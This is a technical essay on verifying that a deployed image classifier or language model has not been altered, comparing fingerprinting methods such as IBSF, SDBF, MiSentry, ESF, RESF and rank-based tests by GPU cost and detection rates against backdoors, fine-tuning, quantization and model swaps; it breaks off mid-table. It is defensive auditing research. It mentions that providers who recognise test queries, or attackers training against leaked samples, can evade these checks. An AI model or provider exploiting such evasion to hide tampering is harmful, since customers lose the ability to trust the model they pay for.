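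The comparison by model size mixes two architectures. ViT-L-32 has 12 times as many weights as ResNet50 but needs about 3.7 times as much computation per image, because it divides the image into just 49 patches. With patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, a vision transformer of the same width and depth has almost the same number of weights but needs four times as much computation. The small increases in the table are therefore partly due to the choice of a transformer with large patches.

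Replacing ResNet50 with ViT-L-32 raised PublicCheck's time only from 17 seconds to 18, because most of that time is spent running the autoencoder, whose size does not depend on the classifier. PublicCheck should therefore have needed about 17 seconds on DenseNet121 too, but it needed 4.7. The search may have ended sooner on that classifier, but it is hard to know without the number of steps.

### Making samples in batches

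Running a small network on a single small image leaves much of a GPU idle. ViT-L-32 needs about 370 times as much computation per forward pass as ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but IBSF took only 49 times as long on ViT-L-32. The GPU probably spent most of the ResNet20 run waiting for instructions.

Processing many samples together uses the GPU's idle capacity. Gao and colleagues timed 1,000 search steps for batches of 150 and 300 samples, also on an RTX 3090. They tested three networks, which classified small photographs, traffic signs and flowers.

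| Network | Weights (millions) | Image side (pixels) | 150 samples | 300 samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 32 | 14.1 s | 16.0 s | 13% |
| VGG16 | 138.3 | 40 | 26.4 s | 44.5 s | 68% |
| ResNet152 | 60.2 | 128 | 184.5 s | 408.4 s | 121% |

On ResNet18, the second 150 samples added less than two seconds. On ResNet152, doubling the batch more than doubled the time, so the card was already fully occupied. Batching can therefore make fingerprints for small classifiers very quick to compute, but it saves much less time on large classifiers with large images.

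The number of operations predicted the time taken much better than the number of weights did. VGG16 has more than twice as many weights as ResNet152 but took only a seventh of the time for 150 samples. About nine tenths of VGG16's weights are in its three final layers, which use each weight only once per image, while convolutional layers reuse theirs. ResNet152 also processed images with ten times the area. By a rough count of operations, ResNet152 needed six times as much computation per image as VGG16, close to the sevenfold difference in measured time.

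Memory limits the size of a batch. Sensitive samples needed 14.2 gigabytes for one ViT-L-32 image, including 1.2 for the weights, so two images at once would probably exceed the card's 24 gigabytes. IBSF needed 3.4 gigabytes for one image, including the same weights, so about ten would fit at once.

### A pool of 1,000 samples

Bai and colleagues made 1,000 samples with each method and drew a few at random for each check. At the measured speeds for ViT-L-32, making 1,000 samples one at a time would take 2.3 hours with IBSF, 5 hours with PublicCheck and 54 hours with sensitive samples. If a comparable card rents for 30 cents an hour, that would cost about $0.70, $1.50 and $16, respectively.

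The figure for sensitive samples may be far too low. Bai and colleagues picked the best 10 out of every 100 candidates, so a pool of 1,000 samples requires 10,000 candidates. If the 193 seconds in the table is the time for one candidate, the pool would take 537 hours, or 22 days, and cost $161. A single card would then be too slow for a customer who updates the model every week.

Wang and colleagues' laptop took 3,690 seconds to produce ten sensitive samples of faces: 2,965 seconds to generate 100 candidates and 725 to choose the best ten. Most of the time therefore went into the 90 discarded candidates. Skipping the selection would save this time but give less sensitive samples.

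Filtering the images further for natural appearance can take even more time. About 25% of PublicCheck's images looked natural enough by Wang and colleagues' measure of visual similarity, but only 1% of sensitive samples did, so generating one acceptable sensitive sample took more than an hour. Bai and colleagues, however, found the pixel changes in sensitive samples almost invisible and PublicCheck's images more noticeably altered, including a wolf with a distorted eye. The time needed per acceptable sample therefore depends heavily on how the customer defines a natural image.

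### Steep boundaries

An image can lie on the decision boundary and still respond weakly to small changes in the weights. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, introduced steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting to find places on the boundary where the response is stronger. The method works with the raw scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. As Hoque and colleagues write it, the search minimizes

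*Var(z) − λ‖z‖*

where *z* is the list of raw scores for the *K* highest-ranked labels and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Reducing the variance makes the scores equal, which puts the image on the boundary. Increasing their overall size is meant to make the image more sensitive.

Each raw score is a weighted sum of the values that enter the last layer, so its gradient with respect to those weights is the values themselves. Images that produce large values tend to have large scores, and a given change in the weights moves those scores further. The size of the scores can therefore replace the gradients that a sensitive-sample search has to compute, though imperfectly, because a score can also be large when moderate values happen to match a label's weights well. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a search can aim for large scores and particular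 probabilities at the same time.

Each step of this search needs one ordinary gradient, as in IBSF. In Gao and colleagues' earlier method, which uses nearly the same objective, the extra term added 1% to 6% to the time of a search that only equalizes the outputs. A competing method that tries to activate as many neurons as possible took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as theirs. The *SDBF* paper reports better efficiency than earlier methods. Any advantage over IBSF probably comes from needing fewer steps, since each step takes about as much computation in both.

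SDBF's search took slightly longer on two classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs and tends to smooth its boundaries. Detection on these classifiers fell slightly at *K* = 2 but remained high for larger *K*.

Gao and colleagues add two stages that change the number of queries. They first attach a small extra layer, generated from a secret key, that reduces all the labels to two and makes a tie easier to reach. They then move the image in tiny steps until it crosses the boundary, and keep the versions from just before and just after. One of the two should change its label whichever way the boundary moves. The second stage took less than a minute. However, the extra layer needs the scores for every label, so a customer who receives only the top-1 label cannot apply it.

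### Searching against a collection of modified models

IBSF and SDBF use no information about how an attacker might change the weights. *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry, which does. The owner first makes modified versions of the reference model, then searches for images on which the original and the modified versions disagree as much as possible. These images are meant to reveal other modifications too.

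CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, the software released with the MiSentry paper, shows what such a collection might contain. It can fine-tune all layers or only the last, quantize or prune the weights, plant backdoors, or train a new network to imitate the original. It can also remove the influence of chosen training examples (unlearning).

Quantized and pruned versions take little computation to make, but versions that need training can take more than the fingerprint. A training step takes about 1.5 times as much computation per image as an ordinary search step, so one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about the same computation as generating 1,900 fingerprint samples at 1,000 steps each. An owner can fine-tune on far fewer images, but has to remake the whole collection for every new version of the reference model.

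The search also has to run the modified versions. A step that uses nine of them and the original takes about ten times as much computation as a step with the original alone. Holding all ten copies of ViT-L-32 would take 12 gigabytes, not counting intermediate values. MiSentry therefore suits a stable model that the customer checks often, because the owner can spread the initial computation over many checks.

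### Detection rates on ImageNet

A fast method is useful only if its samples detect changes. Bai and colleagues' *SDBF* paper compares five methods on ImageNet, with one query per check. The table gives the percentage of checks that detected each kind of change.

| Method | Last layer fine-tuned | Backdoor | Unlearning | Quantization | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4 | 67.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 72.2 |
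| PublicCheck | 42.5 | 82.4 | 59.4 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| MiSentry | 84.9 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| IBSF, *K* = 2 | 56.3 | 84.9 | 68.8 | 90.4 | 85.5 |
| IBSF, *K* = 10 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| SDBF, *K* = 2 | 62.1 | 88.7 | 76.4 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| SDBF, *K* = 10 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.4 |

Sensitive samples took the longest to make in the earlier timings and had the lowest detection rates here. They did poorly at detecting last-layer fine-tuning, which is surprising because the method maximizes sensitivity to those weights. This is probably because the method optimizes for any large change in the output, while a customer who sees only the top-1 label can detect a change only if it alters that label.

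If samples miss independently, detecting last-layer fine-tuning with a 1% miss rate takes 11 sensitive samples, nine PublicCheck samples, three IBSF samples at *K* = 10 or two SDBF samples at *K* = 10. At the speeds measured on DenseNet121, the 11 sensitive samples would take 13 minutes to generate, the nine PublicCheck samples 42 seconds and the three IBSF samples five seconds. For an owner who holds the weights, IBSF is therefore faster and needs fewer queries than sensitive samples or PublicCheck, but PublicCheck remains useful to someone who can only query the model.

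Raising *K* from 2 to 10 helped IBSF most with subtle changes. It increased detection of last-layer fine-tuning by 32 percentage points, but detection of quantization by less than one. Samples with two tied labels already detected quantization 90% of the time instead of the predicted 50%, probably because quantization disturbs many labels at once and lets a third one win. A larger *K* therefore helps a customer worried about targeted tampering much more than one worried mainly about a provider cutting costs.

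Gao and colleagues found quantization harder to detect than backdoors. One of their sample pairs revealed 8-bit quantization 45% of the time on small photographs, 79% on traffic signs and 49% on flowers. Random pairs made by a simpler boundary search revealed it more often, at 55%, 82% and 64%. Their own pairs were much better at revealing backdoors, with rates of 93% to 99.6%. At 45% per pair, reducing the miss rate to 1% takes eight pairs, or 16 queries, which is more than a backdoor requires.

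A classifier with more labels may need fewer queries. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single PublicCheck sample detected pruning 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 10 labels, and more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 labels. They attribute the improvement to the more complicated decision boundary, which gives a modified model more places to differ from the original.

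In their 2024 experiments, Bai and colleagues achieved perfect detection with five IBSF samples once *K* was large enough. They ran 1,000 checks for each kind of attack, but on only ten modified models. If one in four models produced by an attack escaped detection completely, a test with ten models would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

### Precise samples or more queries

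PublicCheck lets the user choose how close the samples are to the boundary. A small noise scale places them very near it but requires a longer search. Wang and colleagues timed the search on face images with a laptop GPU and measured the average detection rate at each setting. The last column multiplies the time per sample by the smallest number of samples that detected every modified model.

| Noise scale | Seconds per sample | Detection with one sample | Samples for 100% detection | Seconds per fingerprint |
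|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.4 | 65.1% | 5 | 222 |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 5 | 46 |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 44.5% | 7 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 9 | 11 |

The most precise samples are a poor choice here because they take almost five times as long as those at a setting of 0.05 and save no queries. Moving from 0.05 to 0.50 saves 35 seconds of GPU time per fingerprint but adds four queries. At 30 cents per GPU hour and 0.2 cents per query, this change saves 0.3 cents of computation and adds 0.8 cents of queries. PublicCheck uses new samples for every check, so both the saving and the added cost recur. The less precise setting makes more sense on a computer without a GPU, where one face sample took 59 seconds at 0.05 and 15 seconds at 0.50.

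At the default scale of 0.05, two samples detected 94.9% of changes, more than the 83% expected if misses were independent. Some samples lie just inside the decision boundary and others just outside, so a boundary shift that leaves one sample's label unchanged may change the other's. Gao and colleagues pair samples deliberately to produce this effect.

These query counts assume that the provider treats test queries like any others. Hoque and colleagues found that most of the reduction in queries, compared with using ordinary images, disappears if the provider can recognize the test queries.

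## Measured costs on language models

Because language models usually pick tokens at random, a changed answer does not prove that the model has changed. If the reference model gives its most likely next token a probability of 60%, an unchanged copy will return a different token 40% of the time. A check with five such prompts will then raise a false alarm 92% of the time.

Settings that the provider controls add to the variation. The most important is temperature. Lowering it makes the model choose the likeliest tokens more often. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of 41 models and found that, on average, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the outputs slightly more than switching to another model of the same family did.

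The size of language models is the other obstacle. The sensitive-sample search needs a gradient for every possible output, and LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, has about 128,000 possible outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. If the search covers all layers, each gradient has eight billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied two image methods, sensitive samples and PublicCheck, to text by treating the most likely token as the label. The paper tested them on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, after planting backdoors by fine-tuning it in three ways. One sensitive sample detected the change 12% to 15% of the time, and one PublicCheck sample 11% to 14%. Ordinary prompts detected it 14% to 24% of the time when tested with the paper's own detector, which was designed for random outputs. The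 image methods might have done better with that detector, but their optimization brought no visible benefit here.

### How ESF avoids second derivatives

Bai and colleagues designed *ESF* (efficient sensitive fingerprinting) to handle both randomness and size. Like the sensitive-sample method, it favors prompts for which the output has a large gradient with respect to the weights. Bai and colleagues argue that the sensitivities of different layers rise and fall together, so a search needs to maximize only one layer's sensitivity.

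The last layer is the convenient choice. It receives a list of numbers *h* from the penultimate layer and computes a raw score for each token *i* in the vocabulary:

*zᵢ = wᵢ · h*

The gradient of this score with respect to the token's own weights *wᵢ* is simply *h*, and the weights of other tokens have no effect on it. Adding up the squared gradients for a vocabulary of *V* tokens and taking the square root gives the sensitivity of the last layer:

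*S = √V × ‖h‖*

Since *V* is fixed, the most sensitive prompt is the one that makes *h* longest. A forward pass computes *h*, and one backward pass computes how to change the prompt to lengthen it. The search needs no second derivatives and no loop over the vocabulary.

### The assumptions behind the shortcut

The formula for the last layer is exact, but the claim that all layers rise and fall together has much weaker support. Its proof assumes that each layer is a weight matrix followed by an activation function and a normalization step, which leaves out the attention and residual connections in real language models.

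It also requires the slope of the activation function to stay above some positive number. The models in the experiments use a function whose slope falls to zero at an input of about −1.28 and is negative below that. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect few neurons to receive very negative inputs. However, the requirement already fails at −1.28, which is only moderately negative.

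A further assumption is that no weight matrix turns a non-zero input into zero. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs always does this for some inputs, and every layer of LLaMA-3-8B has one that reduces 14,336 numbers to 4,096.

Even if the assumptions held, the bound would be loose. It limits the ratio between two layers' sensitivities to a constant that grows with each layer between them. If the constant doubled with each layer, the sensitivities of the first and last of 32 layers could differ by a factor of two billion. The bound therefore allows one layer's sensitivity to rise while another's falls.

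The experiments support the shortcut better than the proof does. When Bai and colleagues maximized the last layer's sensitivity on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the sensitivity of the whole network also rose. They also compared *ESF* samples, which are prompts made with the last-layer objective, with prompts made with the all-layer objective on five models with a backdoor in the last three layers. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, one all-layer sample detected the backdoor 62.2% of the time, and one *ESF* sample detected it 47.6% of the time. On LLaMA-3-8B, the rates were 98.0% and 95.8%. With five samples, both methods detected at least 99.6% of changes on every model, so a few more samples can make up for the shortcut's lower sensitivity. However, a change near the end of the network is probably the easiest kind for the last-layer objective to detect.

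Also, the customer sees the returned token, not the raw scores. If one token has nearly all the probability, its score can change a lot and the model will still return it. Lengthening *h* makes the scores more responsive, but does not by itself bring two tokens close to a tie.

### Fifty acceptable answers

Bai and colleagues allow for randomness by recording the reference model's 50 most likely tokens for the start of its answer. A check flags the served model only if its first token is outside this set. If the service samples only from its 50 most likely tokens, a common limit, an unchanged model raises no false alarms, except perhaps when rounding reorders tokens near the bottom of the list.

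False alarms are a problem when a service has a looser sampling limit. When Bai and colleagues let Qwen-2.5-0.5B choose among 100 tokens, checks with one sample raised false alarms 11.2% of the time. They report only 2.8% for five samples, which is inconsistent with their rule that a single suspicious answer flags the model, because under that rule five samples must raise at least as many false alarms as one. At 11.2%, hourly checks would produce about 980 false alarms a year, so the customer has to know the sampling limit or record a larger set.

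The samples in a check should respond to different changes. The owner picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the sample whose *h* is farthest from those already chosen. This takes one forward pass per sample and simple arithmetic. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B with a backdoor in the last three layers, two randomly chosen samples detected the change 61.6% of the time, while two chosen by this method detected it 88.2% of the time. If detections by different samples were independent, two samples would have reached 72.5%.

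### Seconds and gigabytes per prompt

Bai and colleagues timed both objectives on two NVIDIA H20 GPUs, data-centre cards with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The table gives the time and memory for one fingerprint sample. The last column is the *ESF* time multiplied by 2,500, the number of samples they generated for each model.

| Model | ESF | All-layer objective | Ratio of times | 2,500 ESF samples, one at a time |
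|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 23.8 s / 6.2 GB | 84.3 s / 10.5 GB | 3.5 | 17 hours |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.3 s / 13.9 GB | 206.7 s / 22.3 GB | 4.1 | 35 hours |
| Mistral-7B | 103.0 s / 55.6 GB | 322.1 s / 84.6 GB | 3.1 | 72 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 147.2 s / 63.5 GB | 508.7 s / 100.9 GB | 3.5 | 102 hours |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 299.5 s / 66.4 GB | 1,016.8 s / 105.0 GB | 3.4 | 208 hours |

The all-layer objective took 3.1 to 4.1 times as long as *ESF* at every model size. The average was 3.5, which matches the prediction from counting matrix multiplications for an objective with second derivatives. *ESF* also saves enough memory to fit LLaMA-3-8B on one H20 GPU, which the all-layer objective does not.

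Time grew a little more slowly than model size. LLaMA-3-8B has about 16 times as many weights as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and took 12.6 times as long. But the number of weights is only a rough guide. LLaMA-3-8B took almost three times as long as Mistral-7B, although their layers have nearly the same dimensions. LLaMA's vocabulary is about four times as large, which may slow the search for replacement tokens, but vocabulary size can't explain the whole difference because Qwen-2.5-7B has an even larger vocabulary and took half as long as LLaMA-3-8B.

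The memory figures suggest that the code could use much less memory. For the three larger models, *ESF* used about eight bytes per weight, which is consistent with storing each weight in four bytes and its gradient in another four. The search does not need those gradients, and most open models come with two-byte weights. Storing only the two-byte weights would reduce the requirement for LLaMA-3-8B to 16 gigabytes, plus a small amount for intermediate values.

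### A pool of 2,500 prompts

Bai and colleagues generated 2,500 samples for each model and kept the 500 most sensitive. For LLaMA-3-8B, generating all 2,500 one at a time would take 208 hours, or almost nine days, so an owner who updates the model weekly would never finish before the samples became obsolete. At a rental price of $2 an hour per card, the samples would cost about $830.

Few customers need so many samples at once. Making 25 candidates and keeping the best five would take about two hours. The large pool limits the damage from leaks because, as with image classifiers, an attacker who trains against leaked samples can evade those but few of the others.

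Batching prompts could shorten the work considerably. The length of *h* for one prompt does not depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the gradients do not mix as they do in the sensitive-sample method. The GPU also seems to have plenty of spare capacity. For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,000 steps on a 20-token prompt should take about six seconds at 100 trillion operations per second, but the measured time was 299.5 seconds. With a single short prompt, the GPU reads billions of weights from memory and does very little arithmetic with them, while a batch would use each weight many times per read.

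If batching kept one GPU at 100 trillion operations a second, 2,500 samples would take 4.4 hours. This lower limit is calculated, not measured, and leaves out the forward passes that test replacement tokens. If the program already tests many replacements together, the GPU is busier than this estimate assumes and batching will save less time. Owners can also divide the samples among several machines, which shortens the wait but not the total GPU time.

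### What ESF samples detect

Bai and colleagues made ten modified versions of each model for each kind of change. They fine-tuned some versions on 5,000 examples, with and without a backdoor, updating either all the weights, only the last three layers, or small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged (LoRA). They stored the weights of other versions in eight or four bits.

One sample detected between 43.4% and 100% of changes, and five detected at least 99.2%. The lowest single-sample rate was for 8-bit quantization of Qwen-2.5-7B. Five independent samples at that rate would detect 94.2% of changes, but Bai and colleagues measured 99.4%. They missed about a tenth as many changes as predicted, probably because they chose distant samples.

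Swapping in a smaller model is easier to detect. With fingerprints from Qwen-2.5-7B, one sample detected a switch to Qwen-2.5-0.5B 74.2% of the time, and five samples detected it every time. One sample detected switches between model families at least 99.8% of the time.

Checking more tokens of each answer also improves detection. On LLaMA-3.2-1B with a backdoor in the last three layers, checking the first three tokens instead of one raised single-sample detection from 82.4% to 98.8%. This requires two more output tokens per query but no extra queries.

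### Prompts that read naturally

An optimized prompt is a string of unrelated tokens, which a provider can easily recognise. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, ordinary 20-token passages had a perplexity of 20.3, while *ESF* prompts had a perplexity of 5.6 million. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of only about 152,000.

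Bai and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that rewards similarity to an ordinary starting text. Perplexity fell to 65.8, but detection fell to 27.6% with one sample and 93.4% with five. If the samples' misses were independent, a customer would need 15 samples for a 1% miss rate. Fewer would probably be enough, because the detection rate with five samples is higher than independence would predict.

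Hiding the optimized tokens works better. Bai and colleagues spread 20 of them in four groups through a 100-token context, which lowered perplexity to 42.7 with "comparably high detection rates". Each search step then processes about five times as many tokens, but the running time should grow by less than that if the GPU spends most of its time reading weights.

### RESF

The fixed set of 50 tokens can't reveal a change that only reorders those tokens. *RESF* (regularized-entropy-sensitive fingerprinting) can detect such changes because it compares how often each token appears. Its search uses the entropy *H* of the next token, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The search maximizes

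*J(x) = ‖∂H/∂W‖ − λH*

where *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first rewards prompts whose entropy would shift if someone changed the weights. The second keeps the entropy low, so that an unchanged model gives nearly the same answer each time. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B with a backdoor from full fine-tuning, one sample detected the change 89.4% of the time with both terms, 64.3% with the first alone and 42.9% with the second alone.

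This objective favours different inputs from the boundary methods for images. With two possible tokens, entropy peaks when they are tied, so its gradient there is zero. Changing the difference between their raw scores affects the entropy most when one token has about 82% of the probability and the other 18%. A large entropy gradient is a good sign that a prompt is sensitive, but the search misses exact ties, which are also sensitive.

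For the first 500 steps, the search treats the prompt as a list of continuous numbers, much like an image. For the next 200, it looks for real tokens that preserve the sensitivity with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that uses gradients to propose token replacements and then tests them.

To check a served model, the customer sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules. The first covers tokens outside the recorded set. If the reference model produces such tokens 0.1% of the time, the customer flags the served model when one appears in the first 11 answers. An unchanged model would produce one that early about 1% of the time. The second rule applies from the 30th answer. The customer estimates the temperature that best explains the answers so far, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining differences from the reference model are too large to be chance.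 An unchanged model served at a lower temperature should therefore pass.

An honest provider triggers neither rule, so every prompt uses all 100 queries. Five prompts therefore take 500 queries, while *ESF* takes five. At $0.002 per query, a check costs $1 instead of $0.01.

### RESF's timings and detection rates

Hu and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights but report a running time for only one. Generating 100 fingerprints for a 7-billion-weight model took about eight hours on two H20 cards, or 288 seconds per fingerprint. This is 2 to 2.8 times as long as *ESF* took on the two models of similar size. Hu and colleagues say the entropy objective avoids expensive second-order operations, but they also attribute the long running time to second derivatives. Summarizing the output as a single entropy value removes the loop over the vocabulary, but to increase a gradient's length,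 the program must still differentiate the gradient. It must also process one prompt at a time, as with sensitive samples.

The table compares the percentage of changes detected with one sample. The modified models come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Change | Qwen-2.5-7B, ESF | Qwen-2.5-7B, RESF | LLaMA-3-8B, ESF | LLaMA-3-8B, RESF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights fine-tuned | 97.8 | 80.3 | 100 | 81.8 |
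| Last three layers fine-tuned | 71.0 | 72.7 | 95.2 | 50.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56.2 | 37.1 | 80.0 | 39.5 |
| 4-bit quantization | 73.0 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| 8-bit quantization | 43.4 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 37.9 |

*ESF* did better in seven of the ten comparisons, despite using one query per sample. *RESF* is worth using mainly when the customer does not know the provider's temperature or worries about changes that leave the likely tokens the same.

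Hu and colleagues report detection rates of at least 96.4% with five samples, but some of these rates look too high. They chose the samples at random, and if one suspicious sample is enough to flag a model, random samples can't do noticeably better on average than if each detected changes independently. For LoRA fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, the detection rate was 32.0% with one sample, so the expected rate with five independent samples is 85.5%, but the reported rate is 97.8%. The false alarm rates have the same problem as those of *ESF*, falling from 1.52% with one sample to 0.54% with five on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. A different way of combining the samples might explain both results.

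Checking more tokens adds more computation with *RESF* than with *ESF*, because each additional token needs its own optimization. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, checking three tokens instead of one raised detection of a LoRA backdoor from 42.3% to 68.9%, but generation took about three times as much computation. Hiding the prompt in ordinary text also works with *RESF*, reducing perplexity from 5,729 to 32.2 but lengthening the prompt from 20 tokens to 120.

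### Ownership fingerprints on one GPU

Ownership fingerprints have the opposite purpose, but their running times show how much of the computation goes into optimizing text. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) timed five methods on one NVIDIA L40S, a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, using 14 source models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They tested their own method and LLMmap, as well as Model Provenance Testing, which compares next tokens on ordinary prompts, and ZeroPrint, which measures how answers change when some words in the prompt change. The fifth method, LLMPrint, optimizes prompts so that the model slightly prefers one chosen token to another.

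| Method | Work to make a fingerprint | Work to check a model |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 800 answers of up to 100 tokens | 8 answers of up to 100 tokens |
| Model Provenance Testing | 5,000 single tokens | 5,000 single tokens |
| ZeroPrint | 200 answers of up to 128 tokens | 200 answers of up to 128 tokens |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 20,000 search steps and 10,000 single tokens | 10,000 single tokens |
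| Stemma | 12,000 question variants on each of two models | 160 answers of up to 16 tokens, plus calibration |

Stemma took about 4.5 minutes to make a fingerprint and 38 seconds to check a model. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and, without any optimization, keeps 40 to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. LLMPrint took more than ten times as long to make a fingerprint, even though Zhang and colleagues had cut its search steps to a fifteenth. They estimated that the full version would need more than 240 GPU-days for their three sets of experiments.

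LLMPrint uses GCG, as *RESF* does in its second stage. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLMPrint takes about 0.2 GPU-hours per prompt for Llama-3-8B, or 60 GPU-hours for a full set of 300. *ESF* needed 299.5 seconds on two GPUs for a model of that size, which is 0.17 GPU-hours if both were in use throughout. Optimizing a prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model seems to take about ten GPU-minutes, whether the fingerprint is meant to survive changes or to reveal them.

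Selecting ordinary prompts rather than optimizing them would avoid nearly all of this computation, but the check would need more prompts. The single-sample detection rates in the *RESF* experiments on LoRA backdoors imply that a 1% miss rate would require about 30 ordinary prompts or nine optimized ones.

### Beyond eight billion weights

The *ESF* and *RESF* measurements cover models of up to eight billion weights, so figures for larger models are extrapolations. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, and splitting the model across cards does not slow it down, one *ESF* sample for a 70-billion-weight model would take 17 minutes based on the Mistral-7B time, or 44 minutes based on the LLaMA-3-8B time. Making a pool of 2,500 samples one at a time would take 29 to 76 days, and making 100 would take one to three days. At eight bytes per weight, the program would need about 560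 gigabytes of memory, or six H20 cards. With two-byte weights and no stored weight gradients, two cards would probably be enough.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's blocks, so the total number of weights is a poor guide to generation time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues needed about 0.1 GPU-hours per LLMPrint prompt for GPT-OSS-20B, half as much as for Llama-3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion weights but uses about 3.6 billion for each token. The faster H200 card used for this model may also have reduced the time.

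Memory does not shrink in the same way, because the computer has to keep every expert in memory. A model with a trillion weights needs two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 21 H20 cards, even if each token uses only 32 billion weights. A prompt also can't reveal a change to an expert that none of its tokens pass through. The owner would have to choose prompts that together use all the experts, and five short ones may not be enough.

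## How many queries reveal a changed language model

Optimized prompts can detect a changed language model in about five queries, but making them requires the model's weights and, for larger models, hours of GPU time. Ordinary prompts take almost no computation to make, but the customer has to send more queries and collect samples of the reference model's answers.

The number of queries needed depends on how much the change shifts the model's answers. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the most likely next token from 60% to 59%. If the service returns token probabilities, a single query can reveal the drop, provided that hardware differences alter the probability by much less than a percentage point. If the service returns only text, the customer has to estimate the probability by repeating the query. Detecting the change 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate then takes about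 26,000 queries. If the probability falls to 40% instead, 65 queries are enough. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift one-twentieth the size needs 400 times as many.

These figures apply when the customer knows the original 60% exactly, from a local copy of the model. A customer who has to estimate it from samples needs twice as many queries to the served model, and that same number to the reference model.

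Log Probability Tracking, a 2026 method, detects changes in a model by following the average log-probability of a single token. Few customers can use it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that resellers rarely pass on probabilities and that closed providers return them only for the few most likely tokens. Most research has therefore focused on output text.

### Comparing two sets of answers

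Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing (MET) in 2024. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both models and computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of answers. This is the average similarity within the first set plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets.

For example, suppose the prompt asks for a random number. The reference model answers 42, 42, 42 and 37, and the served model answers 37, 37, 37 and 42. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Half of the pairs within each set match, and so do 37.5% of the pairs across the sets, which gives

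*0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25*

To judge whether 0.25 is large, the customer pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 34 give a discrepancy of at least 0.25, so there is little evidence of a change. If the reference model had always answered 42 and the served model always 37, only two of the 70 splits would have matched the observed discrepancy. That is 2.9%, below the usual 5% limit.

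For longer answers, MET compares the characters at each position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 100 queries, ten for each of ten prompts, and answers of up to 30 tokens. Comparing by position makes MET sensitive to formatting. One hosting service dropped the space at the start of every answer from Mistral-7B, which shifted all the other characters, and MET flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MET flagged it 21% of the time.

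### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test (RUT), proposed by Zhu and colleagues, sends each prompt to the served model only once, so its queries look more like ordinary traffic. The customer also runs each prompt 100 times on a local copy of the reference model, which requires that model's weights. Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where the token with the highest probability under the reference model has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. An answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46.

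If 80 of the 100 local answers score lower and ten tie, the served model's answer gets a random position between 0.80 and 0.90. Over many prompts, an unchanged model's positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a changed model's tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching by sorting the *n* positions and comparing each one, *rᵢ*, with an evenly spaced value:

*ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²*

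For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a total of 0.03, and positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. An unchanged model's total exceeds roughly 0.45 in 5% of checks, so only the second set would raise an alarm.

A full check uses 100 prompts, with answers of up to 30 tokens each. At $1 per million tokens, the served model's answers would cost 0.3 cents. The local copy has to generate up to 300,000 tokens, which takes about 55 seconds for a model with nine billion weights at 100 trillion operations per second. This is a lower limit because it excludes the time needed to process the prompts and assumes the GPU stays busy.

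### Four-bit and eight-bit copies

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT and MET on providers that sent some or all of their queries to a quantized copy. The table gives the detection rate averaged over every share of replaced queries from 0% to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 5%.

| Quantized copy | RUT | MET |
|---|---|---|
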